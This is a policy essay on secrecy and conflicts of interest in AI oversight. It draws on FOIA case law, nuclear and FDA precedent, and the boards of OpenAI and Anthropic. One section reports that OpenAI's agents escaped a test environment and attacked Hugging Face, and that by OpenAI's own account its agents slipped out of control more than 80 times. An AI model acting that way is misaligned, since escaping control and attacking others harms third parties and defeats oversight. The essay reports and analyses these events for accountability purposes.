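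At many agencies, a FOIA requester is more likely to be a business than a journalist. For *FOIA, Inc.* (2016), the law professor Margaret Kwoka obtained agencies' logs of requests. Commercial requesters made about three-quarters of the requests at the Food and Drug Administration and 96% at the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces. Some were firms that collect records to resell them. Kwoka proposed that agencies publish the records businesses routinely ask for, such as factory inspection reports, so that staff have more time for everyone else. An agency that licensed AI models would probably have a similar mix of requesters, and the most eager might be AI companies seeking records about their competitors.

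The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has led to the release of information about possible catastrophes. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had a draft update of its study of the worst possible reactor accident. The draft estimated as many as 45,000 deaths. The commission withheld the papers until 1973, when it released them under threat of a FOIA lawsuit.

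### What an agency can withhold

Of FOIA's nine exemptions, the three that matter most for a dangerous technology cover classified information, internal deliberation and business secrets.

Judges can check whether a document deserves its classification, though they rarely disagree with the government. Congress gave them this power in 1974, overriding President Ford's veto, after the Supreme Court ruled in *EPA v. Mink* (1973) that they did not have it. The case began in 1971, when Representative Patsy Mink and 32 colleagues requested documents about a large underground nuclear test planned for Amchitka Island in Alaska.

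The exemption for deliberation protects drafts and advice that come before a decision. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), government biologists had drafted opinions that a proposed rule on power-plant cooling water would jeopardise protected species. The Environmental Protection Agency changed the rule, and the final opinion found no jeopardy. The Supreme Court let the government withhold the drafts because they did not represent a final view. In the release example, the agency could for the same reason withhold a draft in which its scientists called the model too dangerous, although it would normally have to release purely factual material.

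An agency can also avoid FOIA by never taking possession of the documents. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes drugs. The government had a right to obtain the data but had not done so, and the Supreme Court therefore held that the data were not agency records. If officials inspected an AI company's test results on the company's computers and took no copies, outsiders might have little to request.

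### Meetings behind open doors

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 applies to agencies led by several members, most of whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. These agencies must normally announce their meetings a week ahead and let the public watch. They can close a meeting on any of ten grounds, but then generally have to keep a transcript, recording or minutes.

These records can be unflattering. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission taped its closed meetings, and the transcripts came out within weeks. In them, the chairman, Joseph Hendrie, compared himself and Pennsylvania's governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

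The Sunshine Act has large gaps. It doesn't apply to agencies with a single head, such as the Food and Drug Administration. Commissioners can also avoid it by talking in pairs or voting in writing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does much of its business through written votes. But FOIA requires an agency with several members to make each member's final vote available to the public, and the nuclear commission publishes its voting records, often with the commissioners' comments.

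The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies similar rules to outside experts who advise the government as a group. Their committees need a charter and a fairly balanced membership, and they must normally meet in public and make their papers available. The nuclear commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards works this way. An agency can avoid these rules by consulting the same experts one at a time.

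No comparable law covers OpenAI's SSC or Anthropic's Trust. Outsiders don't know how often either of them meets.

### The nuclear industry's private reports

After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to help plants learn from each other's mistakes. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators had not heard about the first incident and made much the same mistake.

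The institute collected accounts of such events from plant staff, analysed them and circulated confidential reports to its members. It also gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on condition that the commission did not release them without the institute's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group linked to Ralph Nader's organisation Public Citizen, requested the reports under FOIA. The commission refused, relying on the exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

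At the time, courts applied a test from *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974). Under that test, commercial information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of whoever supplied it. The lawsuit over the nuclear reports went back and forth between the courts for years. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the commission, seven to four.

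Judge James Buckley, writing for the majority, kept the old test only for information that the government requires people to hand over. Commercial information provided voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. The institute did not release its reports, so they were exempt. Buckley reasoned that the government needs voluntary cooperation, and that people who expect publicity will provide less information or be less frank.

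The Critical Mass group objected that the commission had the power to demand the reports, and that the majority's approach would let an agency and an industry keep a submission from the public by agreeing to call it voluntary. Buckley replied that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers to maximize public disclosure. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the new test depended too much on the provider's own habits and left courts too little to judge.

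The majority was probably right that plant workers are franker in private, and Davis-Besse shows the value of that frankness. Outsiders could also learn about accidents from the commission, which requires plants to report specified events within set deadlines and publishes those reports. Anyone could learn that a valve had stuck, even if the industry's candid analysis of the error stayed secret. If an industry gave its regulator only voluntary reports, the events could stay secret too under the rule in *Critical Mass*.

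### Food stamps and business secrets

The Supreme Court extended this secrecy to information that companies have to provide. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received through food stamps. After a trial, a judge ordered the department to release the figures because doing so would cause shops little competitive harm. The department accepted the ruling, but a grocers' trade association appealed.

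In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court ruled six to three for the grocers. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "confidential" meant private or secret when Congress passed FOIA, and that the *National Parks* requirement of competitive harm had no basis in the text. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised not to disclose it, but the Court did not decide whether the promise is necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer would have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

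A company that gave an agency its dangerous-capability tests could therefore try to prevent their release by showing that it always keeps them secret. This might protect embarrassing results as well as valuable ones. The 2016 requirement of foreseeable harm, which did not apply to the newspaper's older request, may limit this, but lower courts have not agreed on what counts as harm to a business interest.

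European law gives safety more weight. In *Hautala v European Food Safety Authority* (2019), members of the European Parliament had asked for unpublished industry studies on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. The authority refused, partly to protect the companies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court annulled the refusal. It held that the studies concerned emissions into the environment, and that EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing such information. An AI company would need a different argument for openness, because a model's answers are not emissions. But English law also requires an authority to weigh the public interest before withholding commercial information.

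### What the public sees of a board

Outsiders learn about mission boards from tax returns, securities filings, companies' own announcements and, occasionally, lawsuits.

The OpenAI Foundation must file an annual return, Form 990, which lists its directors, their pay, its large expenses and its dealings with related companies. The return can arrive more than ten months after the year ends and contains no minutes or votes. Small changes between returns can still be informative. OpenAI used to give its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", but it left out "safely" in the return for 2024. OpenAI had also stated in its returns that it would provide its governing documents to the public on request. When a *Wired* reporter asked for them in 2023, the company replied that its policy had changed.

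A public benefit corporation files no public tax return, so Willison (2026), a software developer who compared the two companies' mission statements, had to use Anthropic's charter documents. He found that Anthropic's purpose changed after 2021 from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" to humanity's long-term benefit, and has stayed the same since.

Anthropic's stock market listing has made more information public. The company must now file annual and quarterly reports, and it has four business days to report that a director has joined or left. If the Trust elects a director between annual meetings, the company must disclose any arrangement under which that director was chosen. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's policies, it must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director writes about it. OpenAI had no such duty in 2023.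 The rule doesn't cover Anthropic's trustees, so if a trustee resigned in protest, the company would not automatically have to explain why.

Before the listing, outsiders had difficulty establishing even the board's composition. In 2026 Kingston, a business ethics professor, tried to work out whether the Trust had elected a majority of the board. Anthropic had said in April that it had, but the appointments it had announced were too few to make a majority. Kingston first assumed that the Trust had appointed one director without Anthropic mentioning it, then accepted another commenter's suggestion that the company was counting its president, Daniela Amodei, toward the majority. In May a director announced on LinkedIn that he was leaving, which ended the majority. Kingston's list of trustees also omitted Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic had announced in January.

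Securities law is meant for investors, so it mostly requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. It may not require them to disclose a dangerous test result that is unlikely to affect the share price. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats aligning AI with human intentions as an ordinary problem.

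A stockholder with even one share has a limited right to inspect board minutes, which can extend to the papers directors received. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for ordinary investors, so many people now have this right. Stockholders who suspect wrongdoing need some evidence of it, and the company can insist that they keep what they read confidential.

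Lawsuits can reveal much more. Musk's case against OpenAI failed, but both sides had to exchange documents, and some became public at trial. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) described these as new evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. The coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit his 2025 agreement with the company. After the jury rejected the suit, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that the coalition also wanted Bonta to make OpenAI produce documents about alleged conflicts of interest. Its members could not demand the documents themselves, and Musk could only because he had sued.

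### Looking for the Trust Agreement

The Trust Agreement sets out who can enforce, amend or end Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2023 Anthropic and its lawyers each published a description of the agreement but not its text. Neither description gave the size of the majority that stockholders would need to change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that nobody could judge the Trust without that number, since a few big investors might easily reach a low threshold. Its author asked Anthropic to publish the agreement or at least let an auditor read it and report back, and he suspected that it was secret because its terms were weak. One commenter suggested instead that Anthropic might be hiding strong terms, because investors who had watched OpenAI's board dismiss its chief executive would not want to read about another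 board with that power. Another replied that the major investors presumably knew the terms already. If so, the secrecy kept the terms only from the public. An Anthropic employee told the author that he expected the company to publish more about its governance.

The share offering was the obvious occasion for disclosure. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, as the law allows. The public could not read it for almost five months, although Reuters saw a copy in September and described the founders' new voting power, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A company must file publicly at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, and The Tech Portal reports that it set its price range 15 days later, on 10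 November.

The prospectus describes the Trust's powers in far more detail than Anthropic had before, but it is still unclear whether the Trust Agreement itself is public. Coverage of the offering does not establish whether Anthropic filed the agreement with the SEC, though the list of exhibits in the SEC's online database would show this. The SEC requires companies to file certain documents as exhibits, including their charter, material contracts and any "voting trust agreement". That term usually means an arrangement in which stockholders hand their votes to a trustee, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it covers a trust that holds a single special share. Companies can also black out parts of a material contract that are immaterial to investors and that they treat as private, a standard the SEC adopted after *Argus Leader*.

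The SEC also publishes its staff's questions about a registration statement, with the company's answers, at least 20 business days after the review ends. Those letters should appear in December 2026 at the earliest and may show whether the staff asked for the agreement.

### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The public first heard about the attack from Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to California, OpenAI also first heard about the attack from Hugging Face.

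California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of that month. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office wanted answers about cybersecurity incidents and risks, including the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information. Fifteen states also demanded more openness from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

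On 16 November California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. The state claims that this conduct broke California's law against unfair business practices and created a public nuisance. It wants an injunction, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

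The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's claim that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. If both numbers are right and count the same thing, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents.

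The two figures may not count the same thing. The more than 80 losses of control were not necessarily all successful attacks, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and has not been independently confirmed. Some incidents may have been minor, and OpenAI may have chosen to publish only those that affected other organisations, or may still have been investigating the rest. Even so, an outsider could not have made any of these arguments before the lawsuit, because nobody outside the company and the investigation knew the higher number.

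California and OpenAI also disagree about how fully the company answered the subpoenas. California says OpenAI provided "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also argued that California was singling OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

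OpenAI has some basis for its claim. It published a technical report and independent reports on the attack in August, more than many companies do after a security failure. But Hugging Face had already made that incident public, and the state's complaint is about incidents that outsiders did not know to ask about.

No court has ruled on any of this. California gives a defendant 30 days after service to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer is not due before mid-December. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents, though the judge will probably keep the most sensitive ones sealed. Outsiders might then learn whether the SSC knew about all the incidents, and whether anyone on the committee wanted to publish the number.

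Outsiders would not normally have learned the number from a state investigation either. California's public records law exempts the attorney general's investigative files from disclosure, and the state's AI statute exempts companies' incident reports. The public learned the number because an elected official chose to include it in a lawsuit.

### What secrecy is for

Some of the information in these disputes should stay secret, such as test results that would help a weapon-maker. But it is hard to agree on what to withhold, even when everyone has read the document, and governments have struggled with this in biology. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two scientific journals to publish the conclusions of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets, but to leave out the methods. The board reversed its advice the next year after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers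 appeared in full.

Security is a strong reason to delay publishing details of an incident, but a weaker reason never to publish them. If OpenAI's agents found a flaw in someone else's software, publishing it immediately would help other attackers. Security researchers commonly give the software's owner about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. An AI company could publish most accounts of escaped agents after a similar delay.

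The third reason is candour, which the court relied on in *Critical Mass*. Candour can be protected without hiding the events themselves. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes. NASA removes names and other identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database. Keeping reports anonymous is easier when thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft than when three companies train the most advanced models. Readers could often guess which company a report described, but the engineer who made the mistake could still stay anonymous.

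There is some evidence that openness can also make a board's discussions less frank. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee (FOMC) learned in 1993 that the tapes of its meetings would become public, and it now releases transcripts after about five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to disagree aloud with the chairman. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) studied the same change and found that newer members conformed more but also prepared better. It concluded that the benefit of better preparation was probably somewhat larger than the harm from conformity.

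The Federal Reserve announces on the day of each decision how each committee member voted. Ben Bernanke, now one of Anthropic's trustees, chaired the committee under these rules for eight years. The SSC could likewise publish its members' votes on each major model without revealing what anyone said. Members might feel pressure to vote together, but a public dissent would be among the most useful warnings an outsider could get.

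Incident counts need even less protection, because an attacker can learn almost nothing from them. The more serious objection is that publishing them would punish the companies that look hardest for problems. A company with poor monitoring might report three escapes and look safer than one that reported 80. Nuclear regulators deal with this by defining which events every plant must report, and AI companies could agree on similar definitions. Pusateri says OpenAI has created a framework for identifying when its agents depart from the company's instructions or goals, so OpenAI may already have a starting point.

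The case for secrecy is weakest for governing documents. The Trust Agreement contains no instructions for making a pathogen and no details of unpatched software flaws. Publishing it might unsettle some investors or help someone trying to take over the company, but Anthropic asks the public to rely on the Trust as a safeguard, and people can't judge a safeguard without knowing who can disable it.

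## What happens when the decision-maker stands to gain?

Anyone judging a safeguard also needs to know what its decision-makers stand to gain. In the release example, approving the model might earn its developer billions of dollars, so a decision-maker who owned part of the company would have a reason to interpret the test results favorably. Federal law tries to keep people with such a stake out of the decision, while corporate law mostly lets them take part.

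### The criminal rule for officials

Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for an executive-branch official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would affect the official's own finances. Giving advice or a recommendation counts as taking part. The ban also covers matters that would affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child or a business partner, or of any organisation that the official serves as a director, officer, trustee or employee, or is negotiating to join. An offender can go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the breach was wilful.

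In 2006 Lester Crawford, who had recently resigned as head of the Food and Drug Administration, pleaded guilty to a conflict of interest and to misreporting his investments. He had led the agency's working group on obesity while he and his wife owned shares in PepsiCo and Sysco, a food distributor. He got three years' probation and a fine of about $90,000.

The rule has exemptions. An official may own up to $15,000 of a listed company's shares and still decide a case about that company. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is 180 shares. Diversified mutual funds are exempt. An agency can also waive the rule if it considers the interest too small to affect the official's work. For an expert on an advisory committee, it can waive the rule if its need for the expert outweighs the conflict. Some agencies are stricter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids its commissioners and many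 of its staff to own any shares in a list of companies that includes reactor operators.

Senior officials must publish their assets every year, in broad ranges of value, and report share trades within 45 days. Before the Senate votes on them, nominees agree with the government's ethics office on what they will sell, and they can defer the capital gains tax on those sales. The rules on later employment are looser. Former officials may never represent anyone before the government in a specific case they worked on, and senior ones may not lobby their old agency for at least a year. But most can take a job with a company they regulated. Scott Gottlieb left as head of the Food and Drug Administration in April 2019 and joined the board of the drug company Pfizer in June.

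Section 208 doesn't cover the President or Vice President, and prosecutors seldom use it. The President can also dismiss the director of the ethics office, as Donald Trump did in February 2025. In 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that more than 2,600 officials had disclosed shares in companies that were lobbying their agencies at the time. Much of this ownership was probably legal, because Section 208 lets officials keep their shares if they stay out of decisions affecting those companies.

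### How Delaware clears a conflicted deal

Delaware allows a company to do business with its own directors, but the deal's legal standing depends partly on whether someone without a stake approved it. Before 2025, section 144 of the state's corporation law provided only that a conflict of interest did not by itself make a deal void if the director had disclosed the conflict and disinterested directors or stockholders had approved the deal. A court could still review whether the deal was fair.

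In March 2025, after Tesla and some other companies had reincorporated in other states, Delaware gave directors with conflicts of interest more protection. If a majority of the disinterested directors know the material facts and approve a deal in good faith and without gross negligence, a court can no longer block it or award damages because of the conflict. Approval by an informed, uncoerced vote of disinterested stockholders has the same effect. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal. A deal with neither approval can still stand if it is fair to the company. The law also presumes that a listed company's director is disinterested if the director is not a party to the deal and the board has found the director independent under stock exchange rules. Anthropic gained the benefit of that presumption when it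 listed.

Having colleagues with no stake review a deal is a reasonable way to stop directors from cheating stockholders. If a company buys electricity from a business its chief executive partly owns, the main danger is that it will pay too much, and those colleagues can check the price.

But releasing a dangerous model isn't a deal with a director. A director who owns shares gains from the release in the same way as every other stockholder, so this isn't a conflict under ordinary corporate law. Section 365 of Delaware's law expressly applies the same rule to public benefit corporations, so owning the company's stock does not alone create a conflict when a director balances profit against the public benefit. A federal official who owned 181 Anthropic shares could commit a crime by recommending approval of the company's model, while an Anthropic director who owned 200 million could vote to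 release it.

Corporate law also relies heavily on disclosure of conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they kept it secret, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Directors are more experienced than experimental subjects, but they may be reluctant to challenge a colleague they have to keep working with.

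### Votes on drugs

The best evidence on whether financial ties change safety decisions comes from studies of the outside experts who advise the Food and Drug Administration on medicines. These experts declare their financial interests and vote in public, so researchers can compare their votes with their interests.

Peter Lurie, then at the consumer group Public Citizen, and colleagues published the first large comparison of advisers' conflicts of interest and votes in 2006. They examined 221 meetings of 16 drug advisory committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, as did 28% of all members and voting consultants. Only 1% of members withdrew. Some kinds of conflict were weakly related to how people voted. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at most of the meetings that voted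 on a particular product, but would not have reversed the majority at any of them.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter, a health economist, used a much larger sample in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members who had ties only to the company whose drug was under review from those who also had ties to its competitors. Members tied only to that company had odds of voting in its favour about 1.5 times those of members with no ties. Members who also had ties to competitors showed no clear bias. The effect was strongest among members who sat on an advisory board for the company but for none of its competitors. Their odds of voting in its favour were about five times those of members with no ties.

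Suppose a member with no ties would vote for a drug half the time. The same member would vote for it about 60% of the time if they had a tie only to its maker, and 83% of the time if they advised only that maker.

Neither study shows that money caused the votes. A company may hire experts who already like its drug, and experts who think a treatment is promising may be happy to advise its maker. But when choosing a decision-maker, the cause matters less than the pattern, because a committee full of people who already favor a company is also a poor check on it.

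Lurie's finding that excluding members with conflicts of interest would not have changed a majority is less reassuring for a small board. A drug committee may have a dozen or more voters, and the agency makes the final decision. On a committee of four or five with the power to stop a release, one different vote can change the outcome.

Strict rules also make it harder to find qualified people. In 2007 Congress required the Food and Drug Administration to grant fewer conflict-of-interest waivers, but it dropped that limit in 2012, partly because the agency had trouble filling advisory committee seats. Finding experts would be even harder in AI, since many of the people who understand the most advanced models work or used to work for the companies that build them. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that an agency short of experts should prefer an expert who has worked with several developers to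 one who has worked with only the applicant.

Conflicts can also arise after the vote, too late to appear in a declaration signed on the day of the meeting. In 2018 the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* that 40 of 107 doctors who had voted on drug committees later received more than $10,000 in earnings or research support from the makers of drugs their panels had backed, or from competitors.

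### Nine directors on both boards

Sitting on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group is a more basic conflict than owning shares. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the company's first year under its agreement with California, counts 11 Foundation directors and says that all but two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, also sit on the Group's board. The count relies partly on OpenAI's announcements. The directors on both boards include David Vélez and Robin Vince, two bank executives who joined in July.

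The agreement gave the Foundation a year to add one director without a seat at the company, and it appointed Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. The report card calls this the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move after the attack on Hugging Face. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with an honest attempt to get more safety expertise quickly.

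Overlapping boards are normal in corporate groups, because a parent company usually shares its subsidiary's interest in making money. The Foundation, however, exists partly for occasions when it should put something else ahead of its subsidiary's profit. OpenAI Group's charter reduces this conflict by requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions, but it can't make them forget the revenue discussions they also take part in.

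Section 208 would be much stricter for these directors, because it treats an organisation's financial interests as belonging to everyone on its board. If the Foundation were a federal agency, nine of its 11 directors would normally need a waiver to decide whether OpenAI could release a model. Even the other two are not complete outsiders. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses and has worked with OpenAI and its competitors. Pham-Kanter's evidence suggests that working with competitors as well is better than working with OpenAI alone.

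### Sam Altman's investments

Altman says he has no direct stake in OpenAI, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he confirmed an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. His stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI have caused more trouble. A document that Elon Musk's lawyer showed in court in May 2026 gave the value of his holdings in nine such companies at the end of 2025. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), the holdings included $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

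The report card calls these dealings a pattern of self-dealing. The court document supports the report card's figures for the stakes, but no court has found that OpenAI paid too much or that Altman broke a duty. The holdings vary enormously in size. Altman's stake in Cerebras, a chipmaker, was worth $3.2 million, a small fraction of his wealth. The report card says that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Adam D'Angelo, who sits on the SSC, also own Cerebras shares. It puts OpenAI's contract with Cerebras at $20 billion, while Reuters reports $10 billion, perhaps because the companies later enlarged it.

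Helion is the more serious case. Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to consider working with the company and vouched for the deal. Helion signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2024, and Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign. He left Helion's board in March 2026, while the companies were discussing a larger deal.

Delaware law would probably accept this, provided that disinterested directors knew about the stake and approved the agreement. Under section 208, recusal at the end would have come too late, because an official who recommends a supplier has already taken part. The same is true of OpenAI's 2024 agreement with Reddit. Altman's stake in Reddit was worth more than $600 million when the company went public that year. Musk's lawyer accused him of leading the negotiations despite an obvious conflict. Altman replied that others had been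 in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms.

A House committee has requested OpenAI's policies on conflicts of interest, and ten Republican state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise the company before it sells shares to the public.

These investments matter more for OpenAI's spending than for the safety of its models. A successful release might help Helion by increasing OpenAI's need for electricity, but even section 208 applies only where a decision would affect the official's finances directly and predictably. Brockman's stake in OpenAI itself is a much clearer incentive. He testified that it is worth $30 billion (*OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*, Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), or about 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation. He does not sit on the committee that can halt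 a release, but the committee depends on what executives like him tell it.

### Trustees without shares

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a stricter rule. In 2023, Anthropic described the five trustees as "financially disinterested". When it announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment, it said he had no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic's rule on share ownership goes further than the federal statute. Under the statute, an official may decide a company's case while holding up to $15,000 of its listed stock. An official who holds more must stay out of the case or get a waiver. An Anthropic trustee apparently can't own any of the company's stock while in office, and Anthropic has described no waivers. The nearest federal equivalent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's ban on owning reactor companies' shares.

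Federal law is stricter on nearly everything else. Trustees file no public list of assets, and the published descriptions of the Trust don't mention spouses, shares in suppliers or competitors, or jobs after leaving. A trustee who broke the rule would not face prison. The Trust Agreement is unpublished, so outsiders can't check how strictly it defines "disinterested."

The rule does not obviously cover charitable gifts either. The founders' shares in Anthropic were worth roughly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, as La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports, which would mean about $120 billion from these shares alone. All five of the original trustees had founded or were running nonprofits. If a founder gave a large sum to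 a trustee's charity, the trustee would own no stock but have a good reason to keep the founder happy. An official who ran a charity would have to treat its finances as a personal interest under section 208. This is a gap in the rule as Anthropic has described it, and does not imply that anyone has used it.

The trustees' independence also doesn't extend to the directors they elect, who make the decisions. Anthropic noted in 2023 that companies often pay directors in shares to align them with stockholders. Financial Express lists 241,408,940 shares, including certain options, for Daniela Amodei, who has a say over the Trust's fourth board seat. They are worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Even if she gives away 80% of them, a 10% fall in the share price would cost her about $400 million.

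The giving pledge probably weakens the personal motive, since few people would risk an epidemic to go from $3 billion to $4 billion. But someone who plans to spend $16 billion on malaria or AI safety still wants the shares to be worth that much, and may feel better about wanting it. The same applies to Anthropic's employees. Mowshowitz says that they hold special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, and he thinks these shares could help the founders overrule the Trust.

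### Paul Christiano's two roles

Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has now helped oversee both companies. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust and left in April 2024 when he joined the federal government's AI Safety Institute. Another of the first trustees, Jason Matheny, had left a few months earlier to avoid conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, which he ran.

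In 2026, Christiano instead joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its SSC while continuing to advise the government on AI, with recusals meant to keep the two roles separate. If he advises the government as an employee, even a part-time one, section 208 treats the Foundation's financial interests as his own. The Foundation's main asset is its stake in OpenAI, so without a waiver he would have to stay out of any particular government matter that would directly and predictably affect the company's value. That might include an evaluation of an OpenAI model, and perhaps a rule aimed at the few companies that build the most advanced models.

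Recusal solves the legal problem but makes him less useful, because the government loses an expert's advice on one of the companies it most needs to understand. The opposite danger is that he learns something in government about a competitor's model and can't forget it when he has to vote on OpenAI's. His appointment may still be worthwhile, because few people know enough to question OpenAI's evaluators and the SSC badly needs one of them.

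### What a disclosure form leaves out

A person with no shares can still want a company to win. Someone who believes that a careful company must stay ahead of careless ones has a reason to approve the careful company's next model, and a stronger reason if a rival has just released one. Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press, in a story carried by La Nación, that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly, and wondered whether Chinese competition would lead American companies to rethink their guardrails.

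Bias that comes from belief is hard for the law to deal with in public bodies too. In *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979), advertisers wanted the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission removed from a proceeding on children's television advertising because he had publicly condemned such advertising. A federal appeals court held that an official writing a rule must step aside only if there is clear and convincing evidence of an "unalterably closed mind". The test has to be lenient, because Congress creates agencies to pursue policies and presidents appoint people who believe in them. Belief in a technology can also help an industry capture its regulator, as critics have often said of nuclear power.

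English judges hold themselves to a stricter rule, which can disqualify a judge who has nothing to gain financially. In 1998 the House of Lords ruled that General Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, had no immunity from arrest. It set the ruling aside within weeks because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, chaired a charity controlled by Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. A similar rule would not work for mission boards, whose members are supposed to care about the mission. A board can at least appoint people who disagree about whether the company should be racing its competitors, but trustees who choose their own successors may not want such people.

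The SSC's dependence on the company for information is harder to remedy. OpenAI's agreement with California requires the Foundation to staff and resource the SSC properly. But *OpenAI Report Card* says that in November 2025 the coalition behind *Not For Private Gain*, the open letter against OpenAI's first restructuring plan, questioned what a handful of part-time directors could realistically do. The report card also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years. Reorganising teams may not reduce the amount of safety work, but it shows that management controls the staff whose findings the committee relies on.

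Public agencies also depend on information from the companies they regulate. Drug companies run most of the trials that the Food and Drug Administration reviews, but the agency can inspect the sites, ask for the underlying data and refuse approval until it gets them. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A mission board that suspects executives of misleading it relies mainly on its power to dismiss them.

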